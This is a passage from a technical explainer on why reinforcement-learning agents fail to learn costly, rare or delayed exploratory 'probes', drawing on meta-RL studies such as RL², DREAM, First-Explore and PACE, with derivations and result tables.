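In this idealised version the agent always escapes, because the exact gradient includes even the smallest probability of probing. Real training estimates the gradient from batches of runs. If the agent probes in 0.23% of runs, only about one in five batches of 100 runs contains a probe, and at 0.019% only about one in fifty does. A probe that takes several moves can easily start out rarer than any probability in the table. For example, an agent choosing at random among six moves will make five particular moves in a row once in 7,776 attempts on average.

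Even in the first row, the probability of probing falls from 50% to 4.5%. By contrast, Mei and colleagues prove that in an ordinary bandit, if the agent starts with equal probabilities and follows the exact gradient, the probability of the best action never falls below its starting value. Probing differs from a bandit arm because its payoff depends on a skill that the agent hasn't learned yet.

### Slow to leave, or stuck for good?

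Mei and colleagues prove that training with exact softmax gradients eventually moves away from such a policy and converges to the best one, with a shortfall that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of updates. The proof assumes that training has some chance of starting from every state. Adaptation runs don't satisfy this, since they all start with an unknown partner and none starts just after a probe. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply, though training can still succeed, as in the calculation above. This also suggests starting some training runs just after a probe, so that the agent could practise its responses however rarely it chose to probe.

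A guarantee of this kind may be of little practical use. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs a task with at most three actions per state in which exact softmax gradients take an extremely long time, even though training starts from all states equally and initially picks all actions with equal probability. The task is a chain of decisions, each of which depends on others further along. The time to learn one decision grows at least as the 1.5th power of the time needed for the decision learned two places earlier. Ignoring constant factors, if one decision takes 1,000 updates, the decision two places later takes about 32,000, and the decision two places after that takes more than 5 million. Li and colleagues designed the task to be as hard as possible, so it is weak evidence about typical games. But the difficulty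 comes from delayed rewards and from decisions whose value depends on one another, and an agent that has to learn both to probe and to respond faces a small version of it.

The natural policy gradient can speed up learning by rescaling the update so that a small probability no longer holds an action back. With exact gradients it avoids the exponential delay, and Li and colleagues point out that it underlies PPO, one of the most widely used training algorithms. With sampled actions, however, it can settle on the wrong action. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) tests it on a choice between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 0. Training subtracts a number called a baseline from the reward, and makes the chosen action more likely if the result is positive. With a baseline of −1, the result is positive even for the worse action, so each time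 the agent picks that action, it becomes more likely to pick it again. In 100 runs at each of three step sizes, the agent ended up on the worse action in 5% of runs at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest. The paper also proves that with such a baseline, the agent has a positive probability of choosing the worse action forever.

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) attributes the difference to how strongly a policy commits to an action that it happens to keep sampling. The ordinary softmax gradient commits slowly enough that the agent keeps trying the best action now and then. It is slow to leave a bad policy, but it can't get permanently stuck in one, at least in a bandit. The natural gradient can commit so fast that a few unlucky samples permanently rule out every other action. A better baseline reduces this risk. In Chung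 and colleagues' three-armed test, all the runs that used the agent's current expected reward as the baseline reached the best policy. They also prove that the problem disappears if training samples every action often enough, regardless of the current policy.

Training can easily keep the probability of any single action above zero. A common method is entropy regularisation, which adds a small reward for acting randomly. Mei and colleagues show that it speeds up learning considerably, although it also changes the final policy. They caution that this randomness takes no account of what the agent is uncertain about. In a kitchen, an agent taking slightly random steps will seldom walk all the way to the other room.

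Mei and Osband instead change the update, giving little weight to rare actions that do worse than average and nearly full weight to rare actions that do better. In bandits, this keeps the agent from getting stuck near a bad policy. In the five-episode game, it would slow the decline of probing but wouldn't reverse it, because probing is the worse action as long as $q$ is below 1/2.

### When one network has to learn several responses

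These calculations give each decision its own logits. A neural network uses the same weights for many situations, so learning to respond to one partner can change how it responds to another. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) studies the smallest case, which has two situations, two actions, a different correct action in each situation, and one shared weight that affects both. If the agent gets ahead in the first situation, training can change that weight in a way that makes the agent worse in the second. By the time the agent has mastered the first, it may almost never pick the correct action in the second, and learning stalls on a long plateau.

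The plateau exists because the agent produces its own training data. If $J_k$ is the agent's success rate in a situation, the gradient contains the factor $J_k(1-J_k)$. In supervised learning, where a teacher shows the right answer every time, the factor is $1-J_k$, so at a success rate of 1% the gradient is a hundred times as large. The plateaus disappeared when Schaul and colleagues trained the agent on random actions, and largely disappeared when they gave each situation its own network.

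Schaul and colleagues list multiple opponents as one source of such competing goals. An agent that first learns to cook for partners who want carrots may become worse at cooking for those who want onions. On average across its partners, it then benefits less from visiting the lower room than it would if it learned every response at the same pace.

### The chicken-and-egg problem

*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) calls the circular dependence a "chicken-and-egg problem" and analyses it in a game with one move per episode. The agent first plays an exploration episode, whose reward doesn't count, and then an exploitation episode, in which one action earns a reward of 1 and all the others earn 0. Which action is rewarded depends on the problem the agent has drawn. Only one action in the exploration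 episode reveals which problem it is, and the others reveal nothing.

The agent learns by tabular Q-learning, which keeps an estimate (a Q-value) of the reward that follows each action. It picks the action with the highest estimate, except that with probability $\varepsilon$ it picks at random, a rule called $\varepsilon$-greedy. For the standard method RL², the estimate for an exploration action is the best that the agent currently expects to earn after seeing the result:

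$$\hat{Q}^{\text{exp}}(a) \leftarrow \max_{a'} \hat{Q}^{\text{task}}(\tau_a, a')$$

where $\tau_a$ is what the agent saw after exploration action $a$, and $a'$ is its move in the exploitation episode.

Suppose there are eight actions and eight equally likely problems. After an uninformative action, the agent always sees the same thing and any guess is right one time in eight, so its estimate of that action's value soon settles near 1/8. After the revealing action, the agent sees which problem it faces, but it has to find the rewarded action for each problem separately. Until it has found some of them, its estimate for the revealing action stays close to zero. The agent therefore comes to prefer the uninformative actions and picks the revealing one only by accident, about once in $8/\varepsilon$ trials. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, that is once in 80 trials, and each particular problem is revealed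 once in 640. The estimate for the revealing action can improve only at this pace. Once it overtakes the others, the agent learns faster both the value of revealing the problem and the right action for each one.

Exploring does not reduce the agent's reward in this game, unlike in the five-episode game. The agent drops the revealing action simply because its benefits take longer to learn than those of other actions.

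Liu and colleagues also prove how large the delay can be. In the general version, each episode has $H$ moves, only one exact sequence of moves reveals the problem, and each problem has its own paying sequence. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions there are $|\mathcal{A}|^H$ possible sequences and equally many problems, $|\mathcal{M}|$. They compare RL² with their own method, DREAM, which trains exploration on how well it identifies the problem instead of on later reward. The expected number of samples until the agent is certain to keep choosing the revealing sequence is

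$$\text{DREAM: } O\!\left(|\mathcal{A}|^H \log |\mathcal{A}|^H\right), \qquad \text{RL}^2\text{: } \Omega\!\left(|\mathcal{A}|^{2H}\, |\mathcal{M}| \log |\mathcal{A}|^H\right)$$

The first expression is an upper bound and the second a lower bound, both up to constant factors, so RL² needs at least $|\mathcal{A}|^H|\mathcal{M}|$ times as many samples as DREAM. With eight actions, that is a factor of 64 for one move and about 4,000 for two. RL² needs more because its agent must by chance try the revealing sequence and then, in the same trial, the rewarded sequence for that problem, and this has to happen for every problem. DREAM can learn from the revealing sequence whatever the agent does next.

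The proof covers a narrower case than the Q-value explanation. It sets $\varepsilon$ to 1, so the agent acts at random throughout training and never comes to avoid the revealing action. The proved gap therefore comes entirely from the rarity of the coincidence. For smaller $\varepsilon$, Liu and colleagues rely on simulations, in which RL² learned even more slowly and DREAM learned faster. Their criterion is also strict. It requires that no later run of bad luck could change the agent's choice, but an agent may explore well long before it meets that standard. Finally, a table can't generalise, whereas a neural network that has learned what to do with seven identities might need little practice with the eighth if the identities have something in common, as recipes do.

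### Language models that stop asking

The same dependence shows up in language models that have to ask questions. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on tasks such as working out a user's hidden preferences or questioning a simulated patient before choosing a diagnosis, in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*. The only reward was for the final outcome. Scores often rose during training, but the questions didn't become more informative and sometimes became less so.

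In a test on the medical task, the researchers replaced all the patient's answers with "unknown". This cut the model's score from 41 to 31 before training, but only from 61 to 56 after training. The trained model was better at the task and relied less on what the patient told it.

To find out why good questions went unrewarded, Zou and colleagues kept the questions and answers the same and changed only what drew conclusions from them. Informative questions correlated with higher reward when a stronger model or a hand-written rule drew the conclusions, but only weakly when the trained model did. The trained model asked some useful questions but made poor use of the answers, so training on reward did little to encourage more such questions.

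They also prove a bound that resembles the slopes in the five-episode game. Let $I$ measure how informative the agent's questions are and $C$ how well it uses the answers. When both are low, and under several technical assumptions, a training step of size $\eta$ improves them by at most about

$$\Delta I \le \eta\,\alpha\, C, \qquad \Delta C \le \eta\,(\beta_I I + \beta_C C)$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta_I$ and $\beta_C$ are constants of the task. An agent that makes poor use of answers can hardly learn to ask better questions, and if its questions are poor too, it can hardly learn to use the answers.

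If this explanation is right, improving one skill should also improve the other. Zou and colleagues tested this by giving more credit during training to questions that drew out new information and less to those that didn't, without directly training the model to interpret the answers. The model asked better questions and also made better use of the answers. On the medical task, a 7-billion-parameter model's final score rose from 50.5 to about 57.

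## Is the cause rare reward, delayed reward or the cost of the probe?

An agent may fail to learn to probe for three reasons. It may hardly ever complete a probe by chance, the benefit may come too late for training to connect it with the probe, or the probe may lose so much reward at first that training makes the agent probe less. In the kitchen, all three produce a cook that stays in the upper room, but each needs a different remedy.

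A simple expression shows where they differ. Suppose a probe gives up reward $c$ and, $D$ steps later, earns an extra $G$ if the agent responds correctly, which it does with probability $q$. Compared with ordinary play, the probe is then worth on average

$$\Delta = \gamma^{D} q\, G - c$$

in the discounted reward that training maximises. (In the five-episode game, $\gamma$ is 1, $G$ is 4 and $c$ is 2, because an agent that probes can't go back to ordinary play.) Training has to estimate $\Delta$ from the runs that happen to contain a probe. If a fraction $p$ of $B$ runs contain one, and returns vary from run to run with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the estimate is typically off by about $\sigma/\sqrt{pB}$.

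A rare probe has a small $p$. A long delay shrinks $\gamma^D$ and usually raises $\sigma$. A probe that gives up a lot of reward has a large $c$. Collecting more runs reduces the error, which helps with rare probes and noisy returns, but it can't make a negative $\Delta$ positive. If an unskilled agent loses more by probing than it gains, training on more data will more reliably reduce probing.

### Probes that chance seldom completes

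An agent that chooses at random among six actions at each move completes a probe of six particular moves once in $6^6 = 46{,}656$ attempts on average. If it must then pick the right response out of four, it gets a useful example about once in 187,000 attempts.

This is close to a worst case, since a cook can usually reach the other room by many routes, and each extra route makes the probe more likely. Rarity is also easy to check by letting the untrained agent play and counting how often it sees something informative. If that happens in a third of its runs, rarity is not the main problem.

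Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, tested five memory networks in a maze where an object near the start shows which way to turn at a distant junction. The agent has to go and look for the object because it sees only the three-by-three block of tiles around it. Three of the five networks chose correctly 49% to 50% of the time, no better than guessing. With a seven-by-seven view, in which the object is hard to miss, the same three reached 67% to 76%. The wider view lets the agents see the object more often without bringing the reward any closer, so at least part of the difficulty was that they seldom saw the object.

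The researchers also tried an exploration bonus for observations unlike those earlier in the episode. It raised the three networks to between 91% and 98%, averaged over ten training runs each. This is limited evidence that rare reward was the cause, because a bonus given at the moment of looking also removes the delay, and either change could explain the improvement.

Probing more often helps an agent little if it can't remember what the probes revealed. In another of their tasks, the agent has to find an invisible path by trial and error, and each step off the path sends it back to the start. The same bonus raised the success rate from 16% to 56% with one memory network, but only from 14% to 18% with another.

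### Payoffs that come late

For a payoff 40 steps after the probe, the choice of discount factor makes an enormous difference:

| Discount factor | Weight after 40 steps | Weight after 200 steps | Gain needed after 40 steps to justify giving up 1 now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.015 | practically 0 | 68 |
| 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 1.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.04 |

With a factor of 0.9, never probing may be the best policy for the discounted score, and no improvement in exploration would change that.

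Raising the factor doesn't always help. Jiang and colleagues varied how much credit their language models received for success in later attempts. A factor of about 0.9 per attempt gave the best final results in Minesweeper, but about 0.6 did better in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and in a simulated web shop. Sokoban hides nothing from the player, so there is less to investigate. That can't fully explain the difference, because the web shop does hide information.

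One drawback of a high factor is noise. A return that includes distant rewards also includes everything random that happens in between. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, derive how this affects the weight update $\Delta\theta$ for an early phase in which the agent can gather information. Without discounting, the ratio of signal to noise is approximately

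$$\mathrm{SNR} \approx \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta] \rVert^2}{C\,\mathrm{Var}[R_{\text{between}}] + \mathrm{Var}_0}$$

where $R_{\text{between}}$ is the reward collected between the early phase and the payoff, $C$ doesn't depend on rewards, and $\mathrm{Var}_0$ is the variance there would be without the interval. Once the random rewards in between dominate, doubling their variance halves the ratio.

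One experiment tested how rewards earned during a delay affect learning, using a task in three phases. The agent can first search two rooms for a coloured square, which earns nothing. It then spends 30 seconds collecting apples. Finally, it faces four coloured squares and earns 10 points for choosing the one that matches. When the apples were worth nothing, agents with discount factors close to 1 learned to search for the square. They learned more slowly when each apple was worth one point. When each apple was worth five points, the variance of the apple reward was 630, and none of the three standard agents learned to search. Raising only the variance, with the average apple reward held constant, also ruined performance.

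A variance of 630 is a standard deviation of about 25 points, against a final reward of 10. Even if finding the square were worth the full 10 points, the difference would reach two standard errors only after about 50 runs with the square and 50 without.

These agents could use the clue but did not learn to go and look for it. Rare reward does not explain this, because some of them came across the square by accident, remembered it and then chose correctly. In a version where every agent saw the square at the start, an agent with Hung and colleagues' memory system solved the task even with a discount factor of 0.96. It had to remember the colour for 30 seconds, but the choice that used it came just before the reward. Agents did learn to look for the square when the researchers changed how training assigned credit. Whenever an agent strongly recalled an earlier moment, the algorithm added part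 of the agent's current value estimate to the reward for that moment.

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, found the same gap in a simpler maze. The agent walks down a long corridor and turns one way or the other at the end, and a clue at the start gives the correct direction. When the clue was visible from the starting point, agents built on transformers (the type of network behind most language models) remembered it for as long as 1,500 steps. The researchers then moved the clue one step behind the starting point. Stepping back to see it carried no penalty, and a random first move would reveal it about a quarter of the time, but the agents failed once the task was 250 steps long. They could still reach the end of the corridor, and they could remember a clue for that long, so the most likely explanation is that training couldn't connect the first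 step with a reward 250 steps later.

Delay can also keep an agent from learning what to remember. When an agent with a recurrent network sees its partner pick up a carrot, the network's weights determine what it stores. To improve those weights, training has to trace an error in a later choice of dish back through every step to that moment. This takes a lot of computation, so programmers often cut the trace after a fixed number of steps, a shortcut called truncated backpropagation through time. If they cut it every 16 steps and the agent chooses its dish 40 steps after seeing the carrot, a wrong choice doesn't directly teach the network to remember the carrot.

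Tallec and Ollivier (2017), in *Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time*, note that truncation biases learning towards short-term connections. *Backpropagation Through Time For Networks With Long-Term Dependencies* (2021) goes further, concluding that a network can learn only connections shorter than the segment between cuts. But backpropagating through the full history can slow learning. In *Memo* (2025), a study of memory in simulated robots, agents that repeatedly summarised their past usually needed much more training because the error had to pass through so many memory updates.

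Cutting the memory gradients doesn't remove later rewards from the return, so the probe can still receive credit for them. But if the network never learns to store what the probe revealed, $q$ stays low and there is little later reward to credit.

The effect of cutting gradients through memory depends on the task. In *When Does Backpropagating Through Policy Memory Matter?*, Li, Huang and Duan (2026) trained controllers for a simulated quadrotor and blocked these gradients without changing what the controllers could remember. This made almost no difference when the controller could measure its speed, but tracking error rose by 34% when it had to infer its speed from remembered positions, compared with 107% for a controller that had no memory. A memory can therefore be useful even if training never directly improves what it stores. These controllers learned from gradients through a physics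 simulator, in episodes of only 32 steps, so the percentages may not apply to agents that learn from sampled returns.

### Probes that cost reward

A test of whether cost alone can stop an agent from probing must change the cost and keep the rest of the task the same. Norman and Clune did this with a ten-armed bandit. The first arm always gives a reward of 0.5. Each of the other nine has its own average reward, drawn for every new bandit from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each pull adds some noise. The agent gets 100 pulls.

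An agent that always pulls the sure arm earns exactly 50. The best of the nine uncertain arms yields about 1.5 on average, so an agent that knew in advance which arm that was would earn almost 150. But an untrained agent that tries an uncertain arm can expect 0 from that pull.

The researchers trained each method five times. RL² averaged 56.1 and, in four of the five runs, learned to pull only the sure arm. The average implies that the fifth run earned about 80. First-Explore, the researchers' own method, which trains one policy to explore and another to exploit, averaged 127.7. UCB and Thompson sampling, two standard bandit algorithms that need no such training, earned 116.8 and 123.3.

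In the control version, the sure arm gives a reward of 0 instead of 0.5, so trying another arm loses nothing on average. RL² then earned 117.9, more than twice as much as before, even though the sure arm now gave less reward. Nothing else changed, including the nine uncertain arms and the 100 pulls.

The second task, Dark Treasure Rooms, takes place on a nine-by-nine grid. The agent starts in the middle and sees only its own coordinates. It has nine steps in each episode and ten episodes in the same room. Eight objects lie hidden on the grid, each with a value drawn evenly between $\rho$ and 2, and the agent collects that value each episode when it reaches the object. In the costly version, $\rho$ is −4, so only a third of the objects are worth having and the average object is worth −1. An agent that visits an unknown object, and returns $n$ times if it turns out to be good, can expect

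$$\frac{\rho+2}{2} + \frac{2n}{2-\rho}$$

from it. With $\rho = -4$, this is $-1 + n/3$, so the agent has to be able to make more than three return visits before the first visit is worthwhile.

Ray Maze, the third task, uses randomly generated mazes with three goals. Each goal has a 30% chance of being worth +1 and is otherwise worth −1. The agent can see the goals but can't tell the good ones from the bad ones, and it can collect only one per episode. With four episodes in a run, a first visit to a goal is worth at most $-0.4 + 3 \times 0.3 = 0.5$. If that goal turns out bad, which happens 70% of the time, trying another in the second episode adds 0.2. By the third episode, a new goal is no longer worth trying. The best possible average per run is therefore at most $0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.64$, since an agent may not always find a goal in time.

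In the last two tasks, the comparison also included VariBAD, which learns a belief about the task and passes it to the policy, and HyperX, which adds a novelty bonus that fades to zero during training.

| Task | Method | Score when exploring is costly | Score in the control version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | First-Explore | 127.7 | 128.4 |
| | RL² | 56.1 | 117.9 |
| Dark Treasure Rooms | First-Explore | 2.0 | 11.1 |
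| | RL² | 0.2 | 7.2 |
| | VariBAD | 0.2 | 9.6 |
| | HyperX | −0.2 | 7.5 |
| Ray Maze | First-Explore | 0.47 | none |
| | RL² | 0 | none |
| | VariBAD | 0 | none |
| | HyperX | 0.07 | none |

In the costly treasure rooms, RL² and VariBAD learned almost at once to stay still. In the maze, they turned on the spot and scored 0 in every test. HyperX kept moving while it received its bonus and gradually stopped as the bonus faded. Ten times as much training in the treasure rooms didn't change this.

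A smaller penalty didn't help much either. With $\rho$ at about −2.8, visiting an unknown object loses only 0.41 on average, and a little more than one return visit makes up for it. First-Explore scored 4.4 in this version, while the other three methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

The scores of agents acting at random suggest that rarity was not the real problem. Random agents averaged −5.5 in the costly treasure rooms, where each object is worth −1 on average, so they must have reached between five and six objects per run. In the maze they averaged −0.23, which works out at a little more than one goal in every two runs. In the bandit, nine random pulls out of ten try an uncertain arm. The trained agents probed less than untrained ones, as one would expect if they had come across probes during training and been discouraged from repeating them.

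### How far the result goes

The strongest evidence comes from comparing RL²'s results in the two bandit versions. This comparison isolates the cost of the probe more cleanly than the treasure rooms do, because setting $\rho$ to 0 in the treasure rooms also makes every object worth collecting. An agent in that control version does well by wandering around, even if it can't tell good objects from bad ones. Ray Maze has no control version.

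The gap between First-Explore and the other methods is harder to interpret. First-Explore uses a transformer and learns by imitating its own successful episodes, while the other methods use different networks and training. It also beat them in the control versions, so cost doesn't explain all of its lead. Norman and Clune left VariBAD and HyperX out of the bandit comparison because both did badly even when exploring had no cost, so the bandit results provide no evidence about how cost affects those two.

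The samples are also small, with five training runs on each side of a comparison. The researchers report p-values below 0.00001, but with so few runs, the test they used can't produce a value below about 0.008. They must therefore have counted something more numerous than training runs, presumably the test environments. This doesn't cast much doubt on the bandit result, where the two sets of runs are far apart, but five runs are too few to give a good estimate of how often training fails.

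RL² can learn to explore a standard bandit. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments indicating that the Bayes-optimal policy is a fixed point of RL² training, so an agent that reaches this policy stays there. But an agent that starts out pulling the sure arm may never reach it. One could test this explanation by training RL² with a sure arm that gives no reward, then raising that arm's reward to 0.5. If the explanation is right, the agent should keep exploring, because it will already have learned to use what it finds.

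Nobody appears to have rerun these experiments independently. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) adapts the treasure rooms for language models, but all its treasures have positive values, so it doesn't test exploration that can bring negative rewards.

Malegaonkar and colleagues came closest to a replication when they added a small penalty, 1/128 for each step off the path, to their invisible-path task. Reaching the goal earns 1, and an episode lasts at most 128 steps. Without the penalty, the five networks with memory succeeded in 14% to 20% of episodes. The penalty reduced every network's success rate to 0%, averaged over ten training runs each. The agents still moved at random, but only on known safe tiles.

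The arithmetic is the same as in the bandit. A 20% success rate yields a reward of at most 0.2 per episode, which offsets about 25 steps off the path. If an agent could remember the path well enough to succeed 60% of the time, its reward would offset about 75 steps.

The same researchers also removed the penalty and instead gave the agent a tiny reward for stepping back onto tiles it already knew, totaling at most 0.1 per episode. Success fell to 2–7% for the networks with memory. Like the sure arm, this reward made the known option slightly better without changing the probe itself.

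In the maze with the clue, a penalty on movement caused no such collapse. Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute this to the agent having nowhere to rest without being penalized. However, three of the five memory networks were already performing at chance in that maze, so a penalty couldn't have made them much worse.

Their results also complicate the idea that a bonus can overcome rare reward but not a penalty for probing. In the treasure rooms, HyperX's bonus failed to overcome the penalty. On the invisible path, two bonuses restored exploration, though one gave only 0.3 times as much reward as each penalty took away. A bonus evidently doesn't have to outweigh the penalty if it keeps the agent probing long enough to learn how to use the results. HyperX's bonus may have failed partly because it faded to zero during training. But the invisible-path results are success rates that leave out the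 penalties, so they don't show how much the agents gained overall.

*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) reports a result that fits this explanation, although it seems at first to contradict it. A language model trained purely to maximise reward explored, and did better than Thompson sampling on three-armed bandits. But no arm had a guaranteed payoff, and the training actions were chosen uniformly at random, so the agent kept seeing the results of exploration even when its current policy would have avoided it. In terms of the five-episode game, $p$ stayed fixed while $q$ improved.

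It also provides some evidence about delay. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 1, the agent scored 0.67 in a small grid world when credit passed from one episode to the next, and 0.41 when it didn't. In the bandit tasks, stopping credit from passing between episodes made no appreciable difference.

### When the causes combine

None of these tasks has a co-player. An arm doesn't react to being tried, and a treasure stays where it is. In a run with a co-player, the three causes can make one another worse. Suppose an agent loses 1 point by probing and earns 5 extra points 40 steps later if it responds correctly, which an untrained agent does a quarter of the time.

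| Discount factor | Average value of the probe to an untrained agent | Value to an agent that always responds correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.98 | −0.93 |
| 0.99 | −0.16 | 2.34 |
| 0.999 | 0.20 | 3.80 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, never probing is the right choice under the agent's training objective. With 0.99, probing would be well worth learning, but training discourages it at first, so the agent may get stuck not probing, much as RL² got stuck on the sure arm. With 0.999, even an unskilled agent gains from probing. A slightly lower discount factor can therefore make a worthwhile probe look like a net loss.

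But the gain of 0.20 may be impossible to detect in practice. If returns vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, which is plausible when the partner also acts partly at random, the agent needs about 2,500 completed probes before the gain reaches two standard errors. An agent that probes in 1% of its runs needs 250,000 runs to complete that many. If the probe takes six exact moves, each chosen from six options, an agent playing at random needs more than 100 million attempts to complete it 2,500 times.

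Discounting also makes a co-player's retaliation look less serious. If a probe provokes retaliation that loses 10 points 40 steps later, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 counts this as a loss of about 0.15 points. In the prisoner's dilemma, where a trial defection often increases reward immediately, such an agent may well probe too much.

In the kitchen, the walk to the lower room takes several moves, uses up time and may pay off only in a later episode. An agent's refusal to go there is therefore compatible with all three causes. To separate them, one would have to change the training one thing at a time:

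| Change to the training | What it removes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Start some runs in the lower room | Most of the rarity | Delay, and the time spent looking |
| Stop the clock while the cook is in the lower room | Most of the cost | Rarity and delay |
| Ignore reward from the first episode | The cost of probing in that episode | Rarity and delay |
| Use many more runs for each update | Much of the noise | The discounting and the cost |

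*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) describes an option to ignore early rewards when training language models to search for information. Norman and Clune point out that the training algorithm must still assign credit to the early episodes that made later success possible, so a long delay remains a problem.

A designer who knows the true payoffs can also reduce noise without extra runs. *When Greedy Wins* (2025), a study of language models trained on bandits, replaces the random payoff of each pull with a reward based on how far the chosen arm's average falls short of the best arm's. This makes it easier to tell which choices were good. But the reward still reflects only the immediate value of each pull, so pulling a poor arm counts as a mistake even when it reveals something useful about that arm.

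## What happened when agents were trained against varied partners and opponents?

The two-room kitchen comes from a study in which Ma and colleagues trained agents in three games against pools of fixed co-players. Their method, PACE, gives the agent an exploration bonus during training. The bonus is larger when a classifier can better identify the co-player from the agent's context. It shrinks to zero over the course of training.

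The PACE paper compares its method with five others that lack this bonus. One, Generalist, is a plain recurrent network that keeps its memory between episodes and learns from task reward alone. The other four (LIAM, LIAMX, LILI and GSCU) also learn to model the co-player or its effects on the game.

### Three games and their probes

Kuhn poker uses three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card. The ego agent moves first and can bet another chip or pass. If it bets, the opponent can call or fold. If it passes, the opponent can also pass, or it can bet, in which case the agent must call or fold. Unless someone folds, the hand ends in a showdown, where both players see both cards and the higher one wins. After a fold, the agent never finds out what the opponent held. A probe in this game is a bet or call that the agent makes partly to reach a showdown.

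Ma and colleagues removed the opponent's clearly bad moves, so two numbers are enough to describe an opponent. These are how often it calls a bet with a queen and how often it bluffs by betting with a jack after the agent has passed.

In the kitchen, the probe is the walk to the lower room.

In the third game, two predators chase two prey, and the ego agent is one of the predators. At every step, both predators lose reward in proportion to the distance between each prey and the predator nearest to it, so they do best by following different prey. The other predator always chases the same prey, and each prey runs back and forth along its own path. The ego agent sees only a small circle around itself unless it is touching one of four watchtowers near the corners of the map, which let it see everything. A trip to a tower earns no reward and may take the agent away from the prey.

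| Game | Co-players in training | Co-players in the test | Episodes in a run | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 40 | 10 | 100 | 5 million |
| Kitchen | 18 | 9 | 5 | 30 million |
| Predator-prey | 16 combinations | 24 combinations | 5 | 15 million |

The researchers trained each method three times in each game, then tested it with co-players it had never met. (GSCU had a different training schedule, because it learns its opponent model separately.)

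### The scores

The scores below are averages over whole runs, so they reflect any reward the agent lost by probing. They exclude the bonus. The oracle is a set of best responses that the researchers designed separately for each test co-player. It requires no probing, so no real agent could be expected to match it.

| Method | Kuhn poker (chips per hand) | Kitchen (success rate) | Predator-prey (reward per episode) |
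|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.077 | 1.0 | −2.82 |
| PACE | 0.047 | 0.553 | −3.93 |
| Generalist | 0.012 | 0.111 | −4.73 |
| LIAM | 0.024 | 0.054 | −4.62 |
| LIAMX | 0.027 | 0.099 | −4.34 |
| LILI | 0.025 | 0.090 | −4.71 |
| GSCU | −0.041 | 0.100 | −4.72 |

PACE closes about half of the gap between Generalist and the oracle in poker and in the kitchen, and about 40% of it in predator-prey. The best of the other methods closes a little over 20% in poker and 20% in predator-prey, but none of it in the kitchen.

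The kitchen scores are strikingly low. If the test partners are spread evenly over the nine recipes, a cook that makes the same dish for everybody succeeds with one partner in nine, or 0.111, which is exactly Generalist's score. A cook that tries a different dish in each episode until one succeeds, and then keeps making it, would average 0.333 over five episodes without visiting the lower room, provided it always has time to finish. The methods without a bonus seem to have learned neither this simpler way of adapting nor the walk to the lower room. PACE scored above 0.333.

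In poker, by contrast, the agent gives up very little to get information. Two numbers describe each opponent: how often it bluffs and how often it calls with a queen. If these are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best strategy that ignores all evidence breaks even, while an agent that knew both numbers from the start would earn 1/12 of a chip per hand, or about 0.083. The agent should bluff with a jack only if the opponent calls with a queen less than a third of the time, and it should call with a queen only if the opponent bluffs more than a third of the time. It can learn a good deal about both numbers from moves that lose nothing against an average opponent. Calling with a queen is the better move anyway, and it tests how often the opponent bluffs. Betting with a king earns as much as passing, and it tests how often the opponent calls.

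PACE's higher score in poker probably has more to do with how it used information than with how much it collected. It reached a showdown in about 64% of its first ten hands, while LILI stayed at about 60% for the whole run, a difference of less than half a showdown per ten hands. Most of the other methods hardly improved during a run, even though they saw plenty of cards. Some showdowns reveal more than others, so the showdown rates aren't conclusive.

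In the predator-prey game, LIAMX did adapt somewhat without a bonus. Prey sometimes run into the agent's field of view on their own, which may have given it enough to learn from. Ma and colleagues don't report the number of tower visits, so it is unclear how much of PACE's lead in this game came from probing.

### Taking the bonus away

To find out which part of PACE mattered, Ma and colleagues retrained the agent in the kitchen without the bonus, but still trained the classifier as a side task. The success rate fell from 0.553 to 0.173. When they removed the side task as well, it fell to 0.143. The full agent entered the lower room about once per run on average, about as often as it should need to, because a partner's favourite recipe never changes. Without the bonus, the agent soon learned never to go there.

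This comparison is the best evidence in the study because all three versions use the same network, training algorithm and partners. A delivered dish is worth 10 points, so the full agent earned about 4 points more per episode from deliveries than the agent without bonus or side task. The network could therefore represent a policy with a much higher task reward, but training on task reward alone failed to find it.

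The game rewards intermediate steps as well as finished dishes, so the problem probably wasn't that rewards were too rare for the ego agent to learn. Both cooks get half a point when either of them handles an object for the first time and one point when a dish moves forward, for example when a chopped carrot goes onto a plate. The ego agent could earn something within a few steps, whatever its partner liked. These intermediate rewards may have made the problem worse by reinforcing the routine in the upper room, much as the tiny reward for returning to known tiles did in Malegaonkar and colleagues' invisible-path task. Training without them would show whether they helped or hurt.

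Limited memory training may have held back Generalist, LIAM and LIAMX, but it can't explain why PACE failed without its bonus. Ma and colleagues cut the memory gradients of the first three agents every 20 steps, so those agents got little direct training in remembering what they had seen in the lower room an episode earlier. PACE's network averages all past observations instead of passing a memory from step to step, so training can trace a badly chosen dish directly to every one of them. Without the bonus and the side task, PACE still scored only 0.143, hardly better than Generalist's 0.111.

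### Discounting and the length of the run

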